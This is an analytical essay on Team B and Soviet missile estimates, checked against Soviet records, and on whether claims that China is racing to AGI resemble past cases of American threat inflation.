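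The panel's treatment of anti-submarine warfare was worse. American missile submarines could retaliate only if the Soviets could not find them, and official estimates put the chance of the Soviets finding them in the open ocean within ten years as low. The panel noted that Moscow was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound. No new system had appeared. The panel called this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The Air Force's intelligence chief had reasoned in much the same way about missing missile sites in 1961. The panel's more limited claim, that the chance of Soviet success was not zero, was easier to defend. But in December 1980 American intelligence still judged that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70% of Soviet economic value.

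### What the Soviet records contain

Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the Senate committee had judged the procedure without asking who was right about the Soviet Union, and Pipes made the same complaint about the press. The complaint was reasonable, and historians can now answer the question, at least for missiles. Pavel Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the American figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee.

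Accuracy mattered most, because a missile has to land very close to a hardened silo to destroy it. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. The table's warhead totals for 1985 and 1988 come from multiplying Podvig's count of each type of missile by the number of warheads each missile carried.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
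|---|---|---|
| CEP of the first missiles with separately aimed warheads, as estimated in 1974 | 470 m | 650–700 m |
| CEP of the same missiles, as estimated after 1976 | 400 m | 650–700 m |
| CEP of the improved versions tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Hardness of the strongest silos, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 to 25,000 | 1,500 |
| ICBM warheads in the mid-1980s, as projected in 1974 | 7,000–14,000 | about 6,450 in 1985 |
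| ICBM warheads in 1988, as projected in 1981–82 | about 10,000 | about 6,500 |

The panel on missile accuracy, whose procedure the Senate committee had praised, made the official estimate worse. The agencies already thought Soviet missiles were more accurate than they were, and after the panel challenged them, they took another 70 metres off their estimate of how far the missiles would miss. Podvig considers that change minor in itself. The more serious mistake came after October 1977, when neither Team B nor the accuracy panel was still at work. The agencies apparently mistook improved versions of existing missiles for a new generation that they had not expected until the early to mid-1980s.

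Such errors mattered because the number of silos that would survive an attack depends heavily on the CEP. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance *r*. Its chance of doing so is 1 − 2^−(*r*/CEP)². If *r* is 300 metres and the CEP is 250 metres, each warhead has a 63% chance and a pair has an 86% chance. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chances fall to 32% and 54%. If the Soviets fired two warheads at each of 1,000 silos and every warhead worked, about 140 silos would survive with the smaller CEP and about 460 with the larger one.

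In 1981 the agencies officially estimated that a Soviet attack could destroy 75–80% of the Minuteman silos, and that this would rise to about 90% by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that a decade later the Soviets had barely reached the capability the agencies attributed to them in 1981. Even his figures may overstate the missiles' accuracy, because they were tested over 6,300 kilometres and would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 to hit the United States.

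The warhead projections also weaken the complaint that had led to Team B. Podvig takes the early projections from the CIA's 1989 check of its own forecasts. In 1974, the year of Wohlstetter's charge, even the low projection for the mid-1980s was higher than the number of warheads the Soviets eventually deployed. The agencies had underestimated the ICBM force of the 1960s, but they had overcorrected in their warhead projections before Team B first met.

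### What the Soviets wanted

A government may want a first-strike force and fail to build one, so these errors about weapons do not show what Soviet leaders intended. Podvig looked at what they chose to develop. In the "small civil war", a dispute of the late 1960s and early 1970s, they had to decide whether to keep their vulnerable missiles, which were useful mainly in a first strike, or build missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose missiles that could survive. They hardened some silos, designed guidance systems that would work after a nuclear strike on the silo, and kept working on mobile missiles despite repeated setbacks. They also considered deploying guided warheads in about 1977–79, which would have made their missiles much more accurate, but decided against it.

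The decision not to deploy guided warheads is the most revealing, because a country intent on destroying American silos would have had strong reason to deploy them. Hardening helps a country survive an attack and retaliate, but it also helps it fight a long nuclear war, and Team B interpreted the Soviet hardening programme as preparation for such a war.

In the early 1990s, researchers working under a Pentagon contract interviewed senior Soviet officers who had taken part in military planning in the 1970s and 1980s. Podvig reports that their testimony strongly supported the view that the Soviet Union had not sought a first-strike or war-fighting capability. Retired officers had a reason to describe their old plans as defensive, and Podvig says such testimony needs documents to back it up.

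Parts of Team B's case hold up better. If the Soviet missiles of the 1960s were useful mainly in a first strike, then that decade's military writings, which emphasized striking early, probably described real plans. The panel was also right to doubt that the Soviets would stop once they had caught up. The Soviets planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s, nearly three times the American total of about 2,200, although the United States kept its lead in strategic warheads overall.

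The panel was also largely right that the Soviet build-up was not simply a reaction to American weapons, but it was wrong about the cause. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the arms industry and the lack of any means to restrain it. Soviet leaders approved three new types of missile, for example, largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. Ideology had a limited role at best. This fits Rhodes's account of Soviet factories better than his emphasis on the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis. That humiliation may explain why the Soviets set out to catch up, but not why they bought three types of missile at once. They also planned to hold the number of warheads steady once they reached their target, which is unlikely for a government seeking the greatest possible superiority.

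Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, argues in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that the estimates almost never recognised that American policy could change Soviet intentions and forces. Team B had made the opposite complaint, that the same series of estimates treated Soviet programmes as mainly a response to the United States. Podvig's evidence lends more support to Team B on the size of the Soviet force, but the Soviet preoccupation with surviving an attack is hard to explain without the threat of American missiles.

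### Did Team B cause the American build-up?

*Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined whether the outside experts of the 1970s contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. They could have done so only if their views reached policy through the official estimates, public opinion or Ronald Reagan's appointees.

Participants still disagreed a decade later about Team B's effect on the 1976 estimate. Pipes says the CIA drastically revised its draft after the November meeting and in December presented conclusions that agreed with his panel's on all essential points. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the estimate, replied that the agencies had grown more worried each year because the Soviet programmes continued, and that they accepted some valid points from Team B without adopting its views. The Senate committee also rejected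 a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around by 180 degrees.

The wording of the estimates supports a middle position. In 1975, before Team B, the agencies raised the "elusive question" of whether Soviet leaders sought some form of superiority. By early 1978 they were saying that the Soviet Union rejected American ideas of strategic stability and wanted to be able to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. The tone was hardening before the panel met and hardened further afterwards. The clearest documented effect on a number, the revised figure for missile accuracy, came from a different panel.

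Team B's effect on public opinion is harder to trace. Reports of the exercise appeared in the Boston Globe in October 1976 and on the front page of The New York Times on 26 December, weeks before Jimmy Carter took office. Carter had promised to negotiate SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic weapons, and to cut the defence budget by $5 billion. According to Pipes, Carter's own officials studied the question and concluded that Team B had been right, and in 1980 a presidential directive shifted American targeting towards Soviet military and political targets. That sequence does not show that Team B caused the shift, and the officials relied on estimates of Soviet missiles that were by then badly inflated.

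Team B's links to the Committee on the Present Danger are personal and well documented. Nitze helped to found the committee, and Pipes joined its executive in early 1977 and wrote two of its policy statements, one of them against SALT II. The committee commissioned polls, held press conferences and made the treaty its particular target. But Pipes dates its founding to the summer of 1976, before his panel had written anything, and Zaitchik puts the start of its campaign a year earlier, so its members did not need Team B to form their views. The treaty also failed because Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

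Reagan belonged to the committee, and in his first weeks as president he gave high posts to nearly thirty of its members. Pipes served on the National Security Council staff in 1981 and 1982. These appointments brought Team B's outlook into government, but they don't show how much less Reagan would have spent without it. Pipes himself writes that his panel revealed little that was new and mostly voiced doubts that many experts already had.

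The documents connect the build-up more closely to a broader belief that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles. Team B shared this belief but did not invent it. Politicians called the years before new American missiles could arrive a "window of vulnerability". Podvig writes that this idea opened the way for the MX, a large new ICBM, for the submarine-launched Trident II and eventually for Reagan's missile shield. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, but it still recommended building the MX and putting it in the existing Minuteman silos.

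## From Soviet missiles to Chinese AI: the argument and its objections

Few writers on AI cite *Arsenals of Folly*. They usually read Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb* he discussed similarities between AI and the Manhattan Project. The commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, by someone who works on AI governance, does discuss *Arsenals of Folly*. The writer thought it probably less useful for AI than the two earlier volumes, because most of it covers years when nuclear weapons were no longer new. The writer also distrusted some of Rhodes's reasoning, including his use of Kugler's findings. The commentary does not apply the book to China. It comes closest to discussing threat inflation in an anecdote about Western experts on the Soviet Union, who dismissed an accurate forecast of its collapse partly because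 their influence depended on fear of the Soviet Union.

The argument about China comes mostly from people who know the Cold War episodes from sources other than *Arsenals of Folly*. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* relies on *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Ellsberg's memoir. He and Ruhl used the missile gap again in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and so did the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares today's technology lobbyists with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, but it cites the political scientist Jack Snyder for this. Belfield, Ruhl and Lovely leave out Team B, although it is the closer parallel in one way, because much of the disagreement about China concerns what its government wants.

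These writers mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Americans have overestimated their rivals before.
2. The overestimates led to build-ups that nobody needed.
3. Claims about China's AI resemble the claims about Soviet missiles: they come from interested people, under secrecy, with little evidence.
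4. So the United States should verify that China is sprinting towards AGI before it starts a sprint of its own.

### Did Americans usually overestimate their rivals?

Besides the missile gap, Belfield's main case is the German atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to back atomic research, and many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project believed they were racing Hitler. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, also could not promise that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The American project went ahead and at its peak took 0.4%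 of national output.

A commenter on Belfield's post, Stefan, objected that Belfield drew his lessons from two cases that fit and mentioned the others only briefly. The Soviet atomic bomb is the most awkward of these others. The United States expected the Soviets to take a decade to build one, but they tested it in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American intelligence also underestimated the Soviet ICBM force of the 1960s.

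Belfield accepted most of this. He agreed that critics could fault him for choosing cases by their outcome, and that he had drawn mainly on two books. He said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, so that someone about to join a sprint would stop and check. He suspects that overestimates are more common than underestimates, because planners are risk-averse and arms makers profit from fear, but he calls this an open question.

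His defence works, but it makes the first step of the argument much weaker. One mistaken sprint is enough to show that checking is worthwhile, though it gives no reason to think any particular claim about China is false. The Soviet bomb supports checking just as well, since better intelligence in 1947 might have shown a rival moving faster than expected.

Before he and Belfield wrote their article together, Ruhl raised a different objection in the comments, accusing Belfield of hindsight bias. He argued that doubt is not obviously the right response when nobody knows what an adversary is doing, and that in the early 1940s a murderous regime might have got the bomb first. Belfield replied that the scientists were arguably right to start work on the bomb, but that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would have been valuable, and that the build-ups continued even after the truth came out.

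A simple calculation shows what divides them. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is racing, *L* the harm a sprint would prevent if so, and *C* the harm it would do if not. Sprinting is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been twenty times worse than a needless American project, a 5% chance of a German programme was enough to justify starting. If the two harms are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%.

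With AI, *C* may be very large. Rendall and his co-authors think a race could end with humanity losing control of systems far more intelligent than people, whichever country built them. Anyone who agrees should want much stronger evidence of a Chinese sprint than the scientists of 1939 needed of a German one, though someone who thinks the risk is small can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

### Did fear cause the build-ups?

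The Manhattan Project is better evidence for this than the missile gap, since the United States was already testing ICBMs before the Soviets succeeded with theirs. Belfield points out that the atomic project took a lot of persuasion. Washington did little for two years after Einstein's letter, until British encouragement helped persuade it to act. No other power in the war mounted a serious effort. He thinks the scientists' advocacy may have brought the bomb forward by a decade.

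Correcting the mistake that started a sprint may not end it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. The sprint also helped the next rival. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the Soviets caught up so quickly because they stole the results.

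Belfield's most worrying example is a Soviet mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon had already shut down the American programme, but in the early 1970s the Soviets thought the United States was ahead and would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Rendall and colleagues fear something similar with AI. They think China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if American leaders keep announcing a race.

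It is harder to show that fear of China is causing the American AI build-up, because most of the money is private. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors warned of Chinese progress. But the historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), assumes that four technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Even the low figure averages $800 billion a year, more than 400 times the Pentagon's 2024 request. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

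Fear of China has probably had more effect on regulation than on spending. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause Americans to fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

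### Who says that China is racing?

Many of the people who warn about China stand to profit from the warnings. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. But James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, puts American private investment at nearly three times China's. The two men may be using different years or measures, and Lewis remarks that people can tell any story by cleverly selecting AI statistics.

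Companies have interests on both sides. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic wants them tightened, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Knowing who stands to gain does not show whose figures are right, as was also true of the Army and the Air Force in 1961.

Lovely's best evidence comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In a 793-page report in November 2024, the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as an AI model.

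Lovely was careful not to rule out that China was racing. The missing evidence mainly shows that the commission had not justified its proposal. It also weakly suggests that little public evidence existed, because the commission had every reason to publish what it had in support of its recommendation.

Secrecy is a smaller problem than it was in 1960. Chinese companies release many of their best systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. American analysts of the missile gap had nothing comparable. Outsiders still can't test unreleased models or a government's intentions, so the three common claims about China need separate answers.

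**The claim that China is ahead is mostly false.** The United States has more compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, although OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned in 2024 that it faced a "compute gap". Ferguson explains that China cannot make advanced chips cheaply in large numbers because it cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. In a statement he quotes, Anthropic expects the United States to have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightens its export restrictions. China does lead in some of what AI needs, such as electricity generation, the speed of building data centres and the supply of certain rare metals.

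**China is close behind.** This is probably true, if close means about a year. Ferguson reported in June 2026 that Anthropic expected open-source models, foreign programmes and others to match its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, within six to 18 months. That estimate is not specific to China, and Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which gives it a reason to describe its rivals as close. Ferguson himself expected the United States to have such a model at least six months before China. Belfield and Ruhl dismissed warnings of an "AI gap" in 2022, arguing that the United States and its allies dominated chips, important research and talent. The American advantage in chips remains, but these estimates suggest it has not produced a long lead in models.

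Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain how China keeps up. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using it to take American innovations illicitly, and wants Washington to clamp down on it. If distillation is the main reason China keeps up, the narrow gap shows how fast China can follow but gives little evidence about whether it could lead. An American sprint would then speed up China's progress too, much as the Manhattan Project helped the Soviets.

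The public evidence mostly suggests that China is not racing to AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a state programme on the American model would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they are working with much less money than American labs. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

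Other signs are less reassuring. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan in the AI industry, and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both would fit a sprint, but the investment could also be ordinary industrial policy, and the travel advice could reflect a fear of spies or arrests. Someone determined to believe in a secret programme could dismiss the published plans as camouflage, as Team B did with Soviet officials' mild remarks. A better reason for caution is that plans change. The physicist Steve Hsu reported after visiting China in 2024 that officials and investors felt no need to race, because they expected to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough. That was before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and a government with such a strategy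 would presumably speed up once it saw a breakthrough coming.

### The opposite warning

ITIF's *Washington Is Still in Denial About China's Techno-Economic Challenge* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that American leaders are not nearly frightened enough. ITIF is a think tank that campaigns for industrial policy, and its paper covers advanced industry as a whole. The paper lists America's lead in AI among the excuses people give for ignoring Chinese gains elsewhere, and does not claim that China leads in AI.

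Its best examples are electric vehicles, solar panels and batteries. Americans helped develop all three, but Chinese companies then captured much of the world market by producing them cheaply at vast scale, often accepting low profits. Hsu described a similar strategy for AI. A country can be behind in invention and uninterested in a race to AGI and still end up with most of the business, so China's lag doesn't prove that the United States has nothing to worry about.

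But it does not support an AGI sprint. If ITIF is right, the United States needs more factories and a broader industrial base, and putting more money into a few AI companies would be a poor substitute. ITIF also dismisses its opponents by saying that free-marketeers dislike state planning and the left prefers to spend on climate and social justice. That may be so, but it is an argument about motives, like the charge that hawks only want contracts, and neither does much to settle who is right.

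### Can anyone check?

Belfield wants governments to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they sprint themselves. He suggests tracking compute and government spending, and watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. These are sensible things to look for, but the satellite photographs of launch sites that ended the missile gap have no match in AI, since a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, note that AI has no equivalent of a missile count because progress happens in code, datasets and private computers. Belfield and Ruhl, citing the AI expert Missy Cummings, add that AI advances are fairly easy to fake, so a government could bluff as Khrushchev did.

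This difficulty makes inflated claims harder to refute, but it also means that a rule requiring high confidence before a sprint might never allow one, even when a rival really was racing. A standard that depends on how much harm each mistake would do, like the calculation above, avoids that problem.

Compute is the best thing to count for now. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, and Kreps and colleagues include energy use among the signs that could help verify what a country is developing. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build very powerful systems on widely available hardware, which would make a count of chips much less informative.

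Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's progress, and that a fast, open race might therefore be safer than a slow, secret one. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already leads companies to shorten their safety testing. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but a government that believes it is in a race has strong reasons to hide its work.

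### If the aim is to keep a lead

The biggest weakness in the comparison with the missile gap is that Kennedy said the United States was about to fall behind, while most Americans who now call for racing say it is ahead and should stay there. Anthropic, for example, wants American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Proving that China is behind therefore does not answer their argument, and may even encourage them by suggesting that the United States can win.

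Critics therefore have to argue that a lead is not worth racing for. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose reply Lovely published, asks what the United States would do with a year's head start on AGI. It could sabotage Chinese programmes, bomb data centres, sell China access or enjoy the economic growth, and Gwern doubts that anyone has decided which. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had already answered in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down and make its systems safe.

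That is a good reason to want a lead, but if rivals can match a new model within six months, the low end of Anthropic's estimate, the lead would allow only a short pause. If China depends heavily on distillation, an American pause would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than it seems. The United States would still have to use the time for safety, and Rendall and his co-authors see little sign that the Trump administration intends to.

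A large lead is also dangerous in itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, warns that a state which cannot keep up in an arms race may try to disrupt its rival's programme. Ferguson thinks China might assert control over trade with Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

Rhodes's idea of overkill applies only partly to AI. Wiesner could say roughly how many bombs would destroy a country, and past that number another bomb added almost nothing. Nobody can name a similar limit for AI, because people can keep finding new uses for better or cheaper models. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because it is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Lawfare similarly argues that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race.

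Something like the overkill argument may still hold for war between nuclear powers, though. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent or block its missiles, because decoys, mobile launchers and other delivery methods are too cheap and nobody could test such an attack in advance. If he is right, even an enormous lead in AI would not make it safe for either the United States or China to attack the other. His reasoning does not cover trade, science or espionage, where a country can fall badly behind without a war.
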